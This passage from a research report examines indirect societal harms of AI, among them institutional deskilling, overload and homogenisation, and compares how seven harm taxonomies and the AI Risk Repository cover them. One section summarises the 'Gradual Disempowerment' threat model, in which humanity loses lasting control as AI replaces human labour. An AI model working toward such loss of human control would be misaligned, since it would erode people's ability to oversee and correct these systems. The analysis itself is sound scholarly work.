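The consequences can be severe when people cannot challenge a system's output. Hartzog and Silbey cite the case of about 30,000 Dutch parents receiving welfare payments who were falsely accused of fraud after an AI system flagged them, and who had no recourse. That system made predictions instead of writing text, and the harm came from its errors, which makes the case an accident. But a language model that drafted sound decisions in most cases could leave people in the other cases in a similar position if nobody could reconsider those decisions.

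Schmitz and Bryson propose that agencies keep clear human lines of accountability, make sure staff can verify that a system works, and avoid AI where it would harm the agency's legitimacy or its duty of care. The complaints office could, for example, have caseworkers record their own provisional decision before seeing the model's. That would take up some of the time the office hoped to save, which is why Hartzog and Silbey doubt that such rules would last.

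### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the concern from particular institutions to whole societies. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well both because people influence them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and, less visibly, because they depend on people's work and consent. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably satisfied. Even a dictator needs police officers, who might refuse an order.

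If AI does the work instead, governments have less reason to respond to people. A strike by tax officials is much less of a threat to a government if software can collect 95% of its revenue without them. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would also lose less by neglecting its citizens' education or restricting their rights. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which can be less responsive to their people because they are funded by income such as oil revenue. Elections might continue but have less influence on what the government does.

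This outcome could happen without anyone planning it, even if every AI system did what its owner asked. A company that keeps its human staff may lose business to competitors that replace theirs, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. Attempts to protect people can also create new weaknesses. For example, if the government taxes AI companies to support people who have lost their jobs, those people depend on a government that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues think that humanity could permanently lose control over its future this way, and might even die out. Unlike Kasirzadeh's scenario, which relies heavily on misuse, this one could pass all three tests for an indirect societal harm.

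The full argument holds only if AI can do most work better or more cheaply than people, including the work of the police and the army, and displaced workers find few new jobs where they are still needed. Present-day language models that draft letters for officials fall far short of this. Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60% of US economic output has gone to paying for labour for over a century, despite many waves of new technology. Further progress in AI could break this pattern, but governments and companies still depend heavily on people.

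An agency that replaces its caseworkers with a model also loses the people who might refuse an unlawful instruction or report it to a newspaper. This could happen in one office much sooner than across a whole government.

The comparison with oil states is suggestive but not conclusive. Norway remained a democracy after oil made it rich, perhaps because it already had strong institutions or because it still taxes its citizens heavily. If the institutions mattered more, other countries with strong institutions might also remain democratic if AI reduces their dependence on workers.

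### Slow adoption and time to adapt

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have profound effects, but only gradually, even if the technology improves quickly. A review on Jotwell, a website where law professors discuss recent scholarship, illustrates their reasoning with law firms. Developers create a new language model, someone turns it into a legal research tool, and then firms have to adopt it. Lawyers must also change how they work, and courts may need new rules. Each step takes time and gives people a chance to prevent harm.

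The large number of chatbot users does not refute this. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between having access to AI and changing one's work to make good use of it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day, but use rose sharply once GPT-5 began choosing such models automatically. Some barriers to use can therefore disappear quickly when a company changes a default, which would matter if office software started drafting every decision unless staff turned the feature off.

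Institutions that are slow to adopt new technology are also slow to correct mistakes. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost. An agency like that is unlikely to hand all its decisions to AI next year, but it might also take a decade to fix a bad approval process.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the effects may be harmful. They think competition in law and science can turn productivity gains into arms races with little benefit to society. They also acknowledge that their whole approach could be wrong, especially if AI systems become able to improve themselves. They disagree with Hartzog and Silbey mainly about whether safeguards such as professional liability will hold under pressure.

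### One more imperfect way to organise people

Farrell and Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), compare AI to markets and bureaucracies, which also help large numbers of people coordinate by simplifying a complicated world. A price sums up many facts about a product, a government form reduces a person's circumstances to a few categories, and a language model condenses patterns from a vast amount of text. Each simplification leaves out information, and the omissions can favour some people over others.

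In nineteenth-century Chicago, grain merchants introduced broad quality grades so that buyers would not have to inspect every load. The owners of the grain stores learned to mix just enough good grain into worse grain for the mixture to earn a higher grade. Farmers suspected they were being cheated but found it hard to explain how a seemingly technical system did it. Farrell and Shalizi think that people who lose out because of AI decisions may have the same difficulty.

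Statistical models, including language models, also tend to sacrifice accuracy in rare cases for accuracy in common ones. Suppose the complaints office receives 900 ordinary complaints and 100 unusual ones. Its caseworkers decide 90% of each kind correctly, so they make 100 mistakes. A model gets 96% of the ordinary complaints right but only half of the unusual ones, so it makes 86. The office looks more accurate overall, but people with unusual complaints now face 50 mistakes instead of 10.

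Officials also learn from unusual cases that a rule needs to change. Farrell and Shalizi quote researchers Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein, who observe that human officials use a marginal case to refine their understanding of a policy, whereas an algorithm applies the boundary it has already learned, sometimes with misplaced confidence. This supports Hartzog and Silbey's concern about adaptation.

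But human bureaucracies can lose vital information too. Provincial officials in Maoist China exaggerated their harvests, the central government took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. AI could reduce some kinds of information loss, for instance by connecting records in a Nebraska field office with statistics from Florida, or by translating between the jargon of different armed services.

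Farrell and Shalizi also doubt that AI can replace bureaucracy altogether, because officials often have to choose between goals that can't be measured on a common scale. During the Second World War, for example, American officials had to weigh military production against civilian needs. A model can recommend a balance, but no balance is objectively correct. Farrell and Shalizi make a "hesitant bet" that bureaucracies using language models will be harder to control than either enthusiasts hope or critics fear. They expect new errors and conflicts rather than the general collapse that Hartzog and Silbey predict.

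### Institutions that were already failing

Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, objects that Hartzog and Silbey never specify their baseline. According to the abstract of Perlman's reply, reproduced in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, they seem to compare institutions that use AI with institutions as they ought to work. Real courts are often too slow or expensive for the people who need them. Someone who cannot afford a lawyer has to choose between imperfect AI help and no help.

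Perlman disclosed that the AI model Claude had been "exceptionally helpful in drafting the text", although nearly all the points were Perlman's own. In a review on Jotwell, the law professor Paul Horwitz (2026) responded by putting Perlman's name in quotation marks. The joke shows how disclosing AI help can make a reader doubt whose judgement a text represents, even when it has a named author.

Horwitz nevertheless agrees that institutions were in trouble before AI. Public trust had been falling for years, and many people inside institutions no longer accepted their rules and hierarchies. Horwitz's example is the New York Times in 2020, when reporters pressed the publisher over the conduct of the opinion editor, who ran a separate department. In this view, AI speeds up a decline that had already begun.

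Hartzog and Silbey concede that institutions have been "fragile and ineffective for some time", which makes it harder to attribute further decline to AI. That decline can still be harmful, since a weak institution may have fewer experts and less public trust left to lose. Weak institutions may also gain more from AI. For example, a court with a two-year backlog could benefit greatly from a system that finds the relevant documents, provided that judges still decide the cases.

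Horwitz suggests that the two sides also differ in how they treat uncertainty. Perlman wants to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each use, while Hartzog and Silbey's approach resembles a precautionary one. Precaution makes sense if the damage would be catastrophic and irreversible, but their claim of irreversible destruction is the least well-supported part of their argument. The case for caution is stronger for particular decisions that are hard to undo, such as dismissing an agency's experienced staff.

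### Evidence that would favour each side

These disagreements are partly about values, but several of the predictions can be tested.

| Issue | Evidence of lasting damage | Evidence of successful adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | Officials miss more errors in AI drafts than in colleagues' drafts | Officials catch errors in both about equally often |
| Expertise | Staff trained with AI judge worse without it years later | They judge as well as staff trained without it |
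| Unusual cases | Errors rise and rules stay the same | Officials spot the errors and change the rules |
| Accountability | People who appeal cannot get a meaningful explanation | A named official can explain and correct the decision |
| Trust | Trust falls faster in agencies that use AI than in similar ones that do not | Trust follows the same trend in both |
| Dependence on people | Governments become less responsive as AI replaces workers and taxpayers | Governments remain responsive despite the change |

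Researchers could test fairly quickly how well officials check drafts by planting errors in practice cases and telling officials at random that a colleague or a model wrote the draft. A third group could decide the same cases without a draft. The other effects would take years to measure. Because agencies introduce new tools at different times, researchers could compare early adopters with similar agencies that still work without AI. An agency that plans to adopt AI could make this comparison much easier by recording its error rates, appeals and staff skills beforehand.

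## What the main overviews of harm include and leave out

Five of the harms described so far could each be included in an overview of AI harms: texts that no longer show effort or ability (lost signals), institutions that receive more than they can process (overload), homogenisation, the depletion of shared knowledge and skills, and weakened judgement within institutions. Seven overviews published between 2021 and 2026 treat these five very differently.

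### Four ways to order a list

Anyone writing an overview of harms must choose how to sort them. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) point out in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* that this choice draws attention to some problems and away from others.

One way to classify harms is by what is wrong with the text a model produces. This makes insults, leaked private data and false statements easy to find, because a tester can prompt the model and read its answers. Some faults show up only across many answers. For example, a model might write hundreds of fantasy stories without a single female villain, but no individual story would look odd. But a tester could read a million answers without finding out how many letters reach a complaints office, or whether employers still learn anything from job applications.

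Sorting harms by cause, such as misuse or accident, helps people look for who or what was at fault. Shelby and colleagues note that lists of system failures are useful for examining how a technology might go wrong, but often less useful for identifying who or what would be harmed. A harm has no obvious place on such a list if nothing has failed and nobody has misbehaved.

Sorting harms by who is hurt can reveal the harm a system does even when it works well. But someone has to think of every possible victim, and a list that covers users, minorities and children may still omit courts, peer review and the volunteers who write an encyclopedia.

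Sorting harms by stage of development, from the collection of training data to everyday use, draws attention to harms that occur before anyone uses the model, such as low pay for the workers who label training data. But the five harms considered here arise after release, so they would be grouped with nearly every other harm that comes from using a model.

Most overviews combine several of these methods, so whether they include a harm can depend on which method they use for the part of the list where it would belong.

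### The lists that later work built on

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), an influential early list from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, sorts 21 risks into six areas. Three concern what a model writes: discrimination, exclusion and toxicity; information hazards, such as leaked private data; and misinformation. The others are malicious uses, harms from conversation with a chatbot (such as trusting it too much because it seems human), and a mixed area called "automation, access, and environmental harms".

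The team finished in the summer of 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, and expected to have missed some risks that would only become visible over time. They also left out risks that depend on a specific application, which excludes many of the possible harms in courts and hiring.

Of the five harms, homogenisation gets the clearest treatment. It has a paragraph under "exclusionary norms", an entry about language that treats some people as outside the norm, for example by defining a family as a married man and woman with children. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that a model used to write film scripts could "contribute to public discourse becoming more homogeneous and exclusionary". They also describe a feedback loop in which people adopt the norms in a model's text and later models learn those norms from what people write. Yakura and colleagues' podcast study has since found a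 similar influence on people's vocabulary, but not the complete loop.

Several other entries come close to one of the five. The entry on fraud mentions people who cheat in exams by passing off a model's text as their own, but not how this makes honest students' work less convincing. The entry on chatbots that seem human warns that people may hold the chatbot responsible instead of its developer. This is a loss of accountability, but for the company that made the product, not for a public office that uses it to decide cases. The entry on jobs is a better match because it warns that employees may end up in narrow roles, such as checking a model's output for errors, with little chance to develop their skills.

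A year later, a shorter conference version, *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), kept six areas and 21 risks but renamed some of them. The mixed area became "environmental and socioeconomic harms". The paper gives more detail on risks that researchers had already observed than on those they only anticipated.

The main text of the shorter version omits the paragraph on homogenisation and the remark about workers' skills. It still includes warnings that a model may present a majority view as fact and so marginalise minority views, and that a model can preserve the norms of one time and place and make them harder to change. A reader could infer a loss of variety from either warning, but less directly than from the omitted paragraph.

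### Starting from people and society

Shelby and colleagues reviewed 172 papers and frameworks on algorithmic systems of all kinds, including search engines and facial recognition. They finished collecting material in July 2022, also before ChatGPT. Their taxonomy has five main headings:

- representational harms, such as stereotypes
- allocative harms, such as unfairly withheld housing or jobs
- quality-of-service harms, where a system works worse for some groups
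- interpersonal harms, such as stalking and loss of privacy
- societal harms

Their description of societal harms is close to this report's definition of indirect societal harm. They write that such harms are often felt indirectly and "do not necessarily arise from a single incident or problematic system behavior", which implies that a checker can look for harm without first finding a bad output. Like Smuha, they connect these harms with widespread and repeated use.

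The entries below it are much less specific. Shelby and colleagues classed 68 themes from their review as societal and condensed them into five entries on information, culture, politics and civic life, the wider economy, and the environment. The political entry ranges from election interference to wrongful arrest and errors in court transcripts, and they write that these harms affect how a country's "institutions or services function". The economic entry includes deskilling, and the information entry includes cases where dominant ways of thinking spread through algorithmic systems and shut out alternatives.

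Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*, divided their overview into two halves according to where an evaluator should look. They developed it in workshops with thirty experts from industry, universities, civil society and government, and later invited thirty more researchers to extend it. One half covers what people can evaluate in a base system, meaning a model and its components before anyone has chosen a use for them. Its seven categories are bias and stereotypes, cultural values and sensitive content, unequal performance, privacy, financial costs, environmental impact, and the labour of preparing data and moderating content.

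The other half covers effects that people can evaluate only in society. Its five categories cover trust and autonomy; violence and the unequal treatment of marginalized groups; the concentration of authority; labor and creativity; and the natural environment. All five of the indirect harms would have to go here, since effects such as longer queues and less activity on question sites occur only when people use a model. "Labor and creativity" could include lost skills and a narrower range of styles, and "trustworthiness and autonomy" could include officials' overreliance on a model. No category name clearly covers overload or the loss of writing as evidence of ability.

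Solaiman and colleagues focus on active, measurable harms that people have documented or that follow directly from current methods. This focus makes their guide more practical, but also makes it harder to include harms that nobody yet knows how to measure.

### The 2023 revision

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), from a team at Google DeepMind, combines many earlier lists of harms, including those by Shelby and colleagues and Solaiman and colleagues. It again has six areas and, in the detailed version, 21 entries, each with an example marked as real or hypothetical.

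Three of the hypothetical examples are close to the harms considered here. The example for "overreliance" is skill atrophy, such as weaker critical thinking after heavy use of a model. The example for "pollution of information ecosystem" is synthetic or inaccurate content filling freely shared sources such as Wikimedia. The example for creative economies is artistic styles becoming more alike. Experiments have now found evidence for some effects on skills and style, so a new edition might mark these examples differently.

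An entry on the erosion of trust in public information covers the liar's dividend, using the example of people in court dismissing genuine recordings as fake. This is related to lost signals, because both make a kind of evidence less useful to everyone. But doubting whether a recording is real is different from doubting whether a letter shows its writer's ability, and a test for one would not detect the other.

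Weidinger and colleagues also propose evaluating each risk at three layers. For misinformation, a tester would ask whether a model makes false statements (capability), whether people using a particular product believe them (human interaction), and whether trust in shared sources falls (systemic impact). They point out that an effect can be too small to detect in any one person's use but clear across a whole system. They suggest looking for systemic effects such as less variety in creative work, citing Doshi and Hauser, and the erosion of public goods, citing earlier work by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues.

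The framework explains how homogenisation happens better than the taxonomy does. The taxonomy mentions it only in passing, as one way of representing groups unfairly and as an example of damage to creative work. A checklist copied from the taxonomy alone would therefore leave out most of the explanation. Evaluations of systemic effects were also rare. The team collected the tests that researchers had applied to generative AI by October 2023, and most examined only a model's capabilities.

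### Two recent overviews

Chen, Atkinson and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Harms*, sorted 200 studies published between 2021 and mid-2025 into five categories, mainly by stage: pre-deployment harms, direct output harms, misuse, societal and systemic harms, and downstream application harms. The order is only partly chronological, because misuse is a cause rather than a stage and societal harms occur at the same time as downstream ones. The abstract refers to five categories but lists only four. It omits societal and systemic harms, probably by mistake, so someone who read only the abstract would not learn that the category exists.

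The category for downstream applications is the most relevant to indirect societal harms. Under education, Chen and colleagues list damage to the integrity of assessment and to students' critical thinking. Their discussion of assessment is largely about students who evade plagiarism detectors, which is misuse. But when an essay no longer shows what a student knows, honest students are affected too. Chen and colleagues also mention the "systematic undermining of specialized expertise and professional authority", which is part of Hartzog and Silbey's argument about institutions.

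The democratic harms include "discourse dilution", in which large volumes of AI-generated content make people's posts less visible. As with overload, the problem is the volume of text, regardless of what any single item contains. But a reader can scroll past a dull post, whereas a benefits office has to deal with each claim.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the most recent of the seven, sorts risks by cause into the three categories described in the opening section. Its section on human autonomy is the most relevant here. That section's evidence on critical thinking concerns skills, and its evidence on people accepting a system's output uncritically could apply to an official who approves a model's drafts.

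This overview is deliberately narrower than the others. Bengio and colleagues focus the 2026 edition on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what AI can do, whereas the 2025 edition also addressed bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. They intend the new edition to complement broader assessments, such as that of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, so omitting a harm does not mean that they consider it unimportant. The focus on the frontier also suits risks that depend on new capabilities, such as a model helping to make a weapon, better than risks from tasks that older chatbots can already do well, such as writing a complaint letter.

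### How the grading works

There are three coverage grades. "Own entry" means an overview gives the harm a separate entry and explains how it arises. "Wider entry" means the harm appears within a broader entry, even if only in a phrase. "Absent" means the overview does neither. A mention counts only if it could apply when people use a model as intended, because an entry about deliberate abuse leads readers to look for culprits.

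The hardest case is overload in the 2021 list, because one entry there describes an overloaded institution. According to Weidinger and colleagues, a 2017 US government consultation on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally, was "overwhelmed by the high proportion of automated or bot-driven submissions". There is a reasonable case for "wider entry", since an official with too much to read has the same problem whoever sent it.

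But the example appears under malicious uses, an area for risks that "arise from humans intentionally using the LM to cause harm". Its heading is about creating false majority opinions, so the harm it describes is that officials misjudge what the public thinks. The natural remedy is to find and discard the fake submissions. If 100,000 people had each used a chatbot to write a sincere comment, officials would have an accurate picture of those people's opinions but far too much to read. A search for fakes would find nothing. The example doesn't cover this kind of overload, so the grade is "absent".

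If a reader thinks the senders' intentions are irrelevant, the grade would change to "wider entry". The 2022 version and *LLM Harms* would also get higher grades. The 2022 version mentions people "flooding sites with synthetic text" to create false majorities, and *LLM Harms* describes mass-produced hateful posts overwhelming a platform's moderators.

Overload barely qualifies as "wider entry" in Shelby and colleagues' overview. The phrase about how institutions or services function is broad enough to include an office that answers every letter late, and the overview's account of societal harm doesn't require anyone to have intended it. But the phrase doesn't mention volume, and the examples around it are about propaganda, surveillance and wrongful arrest.

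### The grades

Question marks in the table show grades that rest on headings and summaries, which a more detailed passage could change.

| Overview | Lost signals | Overload | Homogenisation | Shared knowledge and skills | Institutional judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues, 2021 | Absent | Absent | Wider entry | Wider entry | Absent |
| Weidinger and colleagues, 2022 | Absent | Absent | Wider entry | Absent | Absent |
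| Shelby and colleagues | Absent | Wider entry | Wider entry | Wider entry | Wider entry |
| Solaiman and colleagues | Absent? | Absent? | Wider entry? | Wider entry? | Wider entry? |
| Weidinger and colleagues, 2023 | Absent | Absent | Wider entry | Wider entry | Wider entry |
| Chen and colleagues | Wider entry | Absent | Absent | Wider entry | Wider entry |
| Bengio and colleagues | Absent? | Absent? | Absent? | Wider entry? | Wider entry? |

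Lost signals and overload are missing most often, each from six of the seven overviews. Homogenisation and weakened institutional judgement are each missing from two, and the depletion of shared knowledge and skills from one. Lost signals and overload are still missing most often when the two overviews with uncertain grades are excluded, each from four of the remaining five. If deliberate flooding counted as overload, overload would be missing from only three of the seven, and lost signals would be the only harm missing from most of them.

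No overview gives any of the five harms its own entry with the mechanism explained. The 2023 entry on the pollution of the information ecosystem comes closest, but its definition refers to false or inaccurate information, so it does not cover a question site that declines because people get good answers from a chatbot. The column on shared knowledge and skills also makes coverage look more complete than it is, because most of its grades are based on skills. A separate column for Wikipedia and public question sites would have more gaps.

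Some of the grades for institutional judgement are generous too. The 2023 list has no entry on officials or agencies. It gets "wider entry" because its area on human autonomy includes systems "circumventing meaningful human control", which could cover the case of a caseworker who has eight minutes to approve each draft. The detailed entries in that area are about individuals, such as a user persuaded by a chatbot to self-harm.

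The seven overviews are not independent of one another. Three share a lead author, Shelby and colleagues quote the 2022 version, and the 2023 list merges several of the others. Chen and colleagues also name Weidinger and colleagues' work among the frameworks that informed their own. A harm missing from the first list could therefore be missing from later ones without anyone deciding to exclude it. The table also covers too few overviews to show how common each gap is across the field.

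### Whether a broad entry is enough

A separate entry for every mechanism might make a list too long to use. Shelby and colleagues wanted a manageable number of categories because they expected their main readers to know little about harms. Broad wording also stays applicable for longer. For example, a phrase about institutions functioning badly, written before ChatGPT, still covers a backlog of chatbot-written complaints, while a precise entry from 2022 would probably have described a different problem.

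A broad entry does not specify what to measure. When an entry lists "lower performance for some languages and social groups", a tester can ask a model the same question in English and Javanese and compare the answers. There is no comparable next step when an entry says only that an AI system may affect how services function. Counting the submissions an agency receives and timing how long each takes to process would be a sensible start, but the entry does not mention either measurement.

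A good compromise would be to keep the broad heading and add one or two worked examples that explain how the harm arises, as the 2021 list does for homogenisation. Readers could still mistake the examples for a complete list. Shelby and colleagues warn that their own taxonomy could divert attention from harms it does not name, and ask practitioners to keep imagining new harms.

### Job loss and environmental damage

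All seven overviews cover effects on work and six cover environmental damage, both of which also build up from ordinary use. On work, the 2021 list has an entry on inequality and job quality, Shelby and colleagues mention technological unemployment, Chen and colleagues have a section on economic disruption, and Bengio and colleagues give labour markets one of their two sections on systemic risks. The 2026 safety report leaves out environmental damage because its scope is narrower.

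The claims about jobs in the early lists were fairly cautious. In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues thought mass unemployment unlikely in the short to medium term. They were more concerned that AI would create a few highly paid jobs in research and development and many poorly paid ones, such as monitoring a model's output. Chen and colleagues include both the underpayment of data labellers before deployment and the displacement of workers after it.

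Job loss, as explained earlier, mostly falls outside this report's definition of indirect societal harm. Environmental damage from running models fits much better. A person who asks a chatbot for a recipe means no harm, gets a good answer, and uses a trivial amount of electricity and water. The damage comes from the sum of such requests and affects the climate and water supplies that everyone shares.

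Everyday use may account for most of the environmental damage. Weidinger and colleagues cite a claim by Amazon Web Services that running models rather than training them made up 90% of demand for machine learning on its cloud. Efficiency gains may help less than hoped, because cheaper computing can lead people to use more of it (Jevons' paradox). *LLM Harms* nevertheless lists environmental damage as a pre-deployment harm, including the use of water to cool data centres while they answer users' requests. Sorting harms by stage works badly here because the damage starts with training and grows with every use.

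List-makers therefore do not overlook a harm simply because it builds up from many harmless acts. The 2021 list offers a clue to how lost signals and overload differ from the harms it includes. Weidinger and colleagues trace risks to origins such as the choice of training data, the way a model learns, and people's intentions in using it. The only risk they describe as growing with the scale of use is environmental damage from computing. People can see that harm without following what happens to the text, because a data centre uses the same electricity whether a model is writing a complaint or a poem.

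In these overviews, people who receive AI-written text from others appear mainly as targets of fraud, abuse or false information. The overviews hardly ever consider people who receive too many honest, well-written letters, such as a clerk with a growing queue or an employer with fifty equally good applications. Overload and lost signals are only noticeable from the position of these recipients, who may never have used a language model themselves.

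## How common the gaps are and why they arise

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,725 descriptions of risk from 74 overviews, a much larger sample than the seven compared so far.

### How the Repository sorts risks

The team searched academic databases and preprint servers in April 2024, then followed up citations and asked experts, which brought the total to 17,288 records. Software trained on the reviewers' earlier decisions selected which records they read next, and they stopped when they no longer found relevant ones. Forty-three documents qualified, and by December 2025 the team had added 31 more that experts suggested.

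The Repository includes only broad overviews in English, and its team excluded documents about a single sector or a single kind of risk. Schmitz and colleagues' study of flooding in public services would have been excluded however good its evidence, so the Repository is a guide to what broad lists contain rather than to what researchers know. Only 13 of the 74 documents deal specifically with large language models, and 27 never define the kind of AI they cover. An author thinking mainly of credit scoring or self-driving cars has less reason to mention an excess of text.

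Slattery and colleagues sorted the risks using two taxonomies. The causal taxonomy records whether people or an AI system cause the risk, whether the outcome is intended, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. Each of these also has an "other" option for mixed or unclear cases. The domain taxonomy sorts risks by the harm done into 24 subdomains in seven groups. The coders followed each author's wording without guessing at what the author meant. One person coded each risk, and nobody has yet tested whether outsiders would code them the same way.

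The median overview covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and coverage ranges from 1 to 20. Gaps are therefore normal, and readers can infer little about a list's authors from a gap in it.

### How often the nearest entries appear

Three subdomains come closest to the harms in this report. "Pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality" appears in 16% of the overviews and accounts for 1% of all risks. "Loss of human agency and autonomy" appears in 34% and accounts for 3%. This subdomain includes people losing the ability to think problems through, and organisations handing decisions to systems that are hard to challenge. "Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort", which includes less appreciation of human skill and more uniform culture, appears in 32% and accounts for 2%. By comparison, 63% of the overviews cover unfair discrimination and 3% cover the welfare of AI systems.

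These shares overstate the coverage of indirect harms, because each subdomain also includes other topics. For example, an overview that discusses only artists' copyright can count as covering the devaluation of human effort. No subdomain covers institutions receiving more than they can process.

Lost signals come up mainly under fraud. The Repository describes that subdomain by explaining that AI text makes cheating easier wherever rewards depend on original thought, and mentions students who hand in generated essays. But the subdomain is grouped under "malicious actors and misuse", and the harm to a student whose teacher no longer believes an honest essay does not clearly fit there.

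The Repository's definitions also affect what its figures measure. It defines information pollution as "highly personalized AI-generated misinformation" that traps people in filter bubbles, where they see only what fits their existing beliefs. Like the similar entry in Google DeepMind's 2023 list, this definition excludes accurate text, so an overview could clearly describe an excess of accurate text without counting toward the 16%.

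Slattery and colleagues leave a risk uncoded when its description is too broad, and give "damage to political and economic institutions" as an example. This is reasonable, since the phrase doesn't specify who causes the damage or when. But an overview can then mention harm to institutions and appear in the data as if it had not. About 14% of the 1,725 risks have no causal code, mostly because the description lacked detail or did not describe a risk at all. The paper does not report how many of them concerned institutions.

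### What the causal codes can and cannot count

Intended results of human action after deployment are the most common causal combination, at 18% of risks. Unintended results of an AI system's behaviour after deployment are next, at 14%. These two combinations correspond fairly well to misuse and accidents, respectively. Unintended results of human action after deployment make up 4%, and unintended results with a mixed or unclear cause another 2%.

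The last two figures total 6%, but this isn't the share of listed risks that are indirect societal harms, because both groups include mistakes that affect one person. For example, someone who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice suffers an unintended result of a human decision, and 38% of the risks under "overreliance and unsafe use" are coded this way for entity and intent.

The same two groups also miss many indirect harms, because the code depends on how an author phrases the risk. Suppose three authors describe the backlog at the complaints office. One writes that people send more letters than officials can answer, which a coder would probably mark as human and unintended. Another writes that AI floods public offices, which makes AI the cause. A third writes that widespread AI use may slow public services, which leaves both cause and intent unclear. Coders most often mark environmental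 harm, the indirect harm that overviews cover best, as an unintended result of AI.

The Repository also uses "intentional" more broadly than people do in everyday speech. The term covers any expected outcome of pursuing a goal, so a publisher who replaces illustrators to save money can fall into the same group as a fraudster. The Repository also has no code for whether a harm depends on many uses together, which is the main feature of an indirect societal harm. The true share could therefore be above or below 6%.

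An early version of the scheme came closer to capturing harms that no single actor causes. It had a code for risks that occur "without an intentional actor"; for example, AI might have unexpected negative effects because of complexity. The coders found that this code described a missing actor, so they moved it from the intent category to the actor category. They then cut every category to three options for simplicity. As a result, the "other" option now covers both harms that no single actor causes and harms whose sources were vague about the actor.

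### What 499 reported incidents contain

Another way to find gaps is to start from reported harms. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, analysed 499 incidents from two public databases. For each incident, two researchers recorded up to two harms and two affected groups, along with every failure that seemed to contribute.

Most incidents involved a failure in how people used the system. The researchers counted 301 such failures, compared with 118 in development and testing, 112 in design and 9 in release. Malicious use was the most common single failure, with 198 cases, many of them deepfakes. Another 80 were "undisclosed or unwelcome use", in which AI replaced skill or effort that somebody had expected from a human. That category is close to decoupling, but a typical case is a public row over one book cover or artwork rather than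 a gradual loss of trust in book covers or artworks generally.

Most of the people harmed were not users. Li and colleagues recorded 108 cases of impersonation or identity theft, for example, and the victims had usually never used the system. They argue that this weakens accountability, because users get the benefits while others bear the risk. At the complaints office, the people who gain are also different from the people who lose, but no one acts out of malice.

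The study also identified a harm missing from the earlier taxonomies it reviewed, "overburdening ecosystems". It found 26 cases, including magazines that closed their submission pages after a surge of poor AI-written stories. This gives overload its own entry, but the definition is narrower than the one used here. It emphasises the burden on people who have to tell AI work from human work and does not clearly cover an excess of valid claims.

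### Why incident records miss gradual harm

Both databases define an incident as a single event, and one adds that it must be sudden. These definitions can miss harms that build up gradually, such as a queue that grows by 200 letters a week. A magazine closing its submission page is easier to record because it happens on a particular day and a journalist can report it.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters between a harm and a public database. The harm must be detectable, and someone must recognise AI as the cause. A record must exist and survive, reach a person who reports it, come to the database's attention, and fit the database's definition of an incident. A tenant who waits eight weeks for a reply knows it is late but cannot know that other people's chatbots contributed to the delay, so the case probably fails at the second filter.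 The paper's example is a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes. No claimant can afford to pursue the case, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having noticed the pattern.

Other research on incidents has the same weakness. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that slow harms such as growing dependency rarely produce a discrete event to report. *Whose Risks Count?* adds that the databases rely on media coverage and so over-represent large companies in English-speaking countries. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) raises the problem that members of the public may lack the words to report a harm even when they notice it.

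A low incident count can be misleading. Li and colleagues recorded only two environmental harms in 499 incidents, one of pollution and one of excessive energy use, but this doesn't mean that data centres use little power. Researchers measure environmental harm from electricity bills and emissions, without relying on incident reports. Measuring overload requires similar routine figures from the institutions themselves.

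### Sorting by output or by cause

One explanation for the omissions is that many lists start from what a model writes, and a tester who reads a good letter finds nothing to object to. If so, lists that start from people and society should omit fewer of these harms. Shelby and colleagues' overview starts there and covers four of the five, though some only barely; it omits lost signals. Much of DeepMind's 2021 list concerns outputs, yet it includes environmental damage, which cannot be seen in any output. Starting from outputs makes these harms easier to miss, but it cannot be the whole explanation.

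Authors may also prefer harms with an identifiable cause, so that somebody can fix the problem. If so, harms with a clear cause should appear in more overviews, and the Repository allows a rough test of this. The last column below gives the most common combination of cause and intent in each subdomain, with its share of that subdomain's risks.

| Subdomain | Share of overviews | Most common cause |
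|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | AI, unintended (64%) |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 60% | People, intended (75%) |
| Environmental harm | 38% | AI, unintended (36%) |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 37% | People, intended (77%) |
| Loss of human agency | 34% | Mixed or unclear (35%) |
| Devaluation of human effort | 32% | People, intended (35%) |
| Information pollution | 16% | Mixed or unclear (41%) |
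| Unequal performance across groups | 16% | AI, unintended (59%) |

The two most widely covered harms have clear causes, but this pattern does not hold among the less covered ones. Unequal performance has a clear cause but is covered as rarely as information pollution, and loss of human agency is covered nearly as often as fraud even though it often has no clear cause. The test also includes only harms that somebody listed, so it would miss any that authors left out because they could not say who was responsible.

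Authors' wish to identify a cause may affect how they describe a harm more than whether they mention it. One example is describing generated essays as cheating.

### What can be tested on a model

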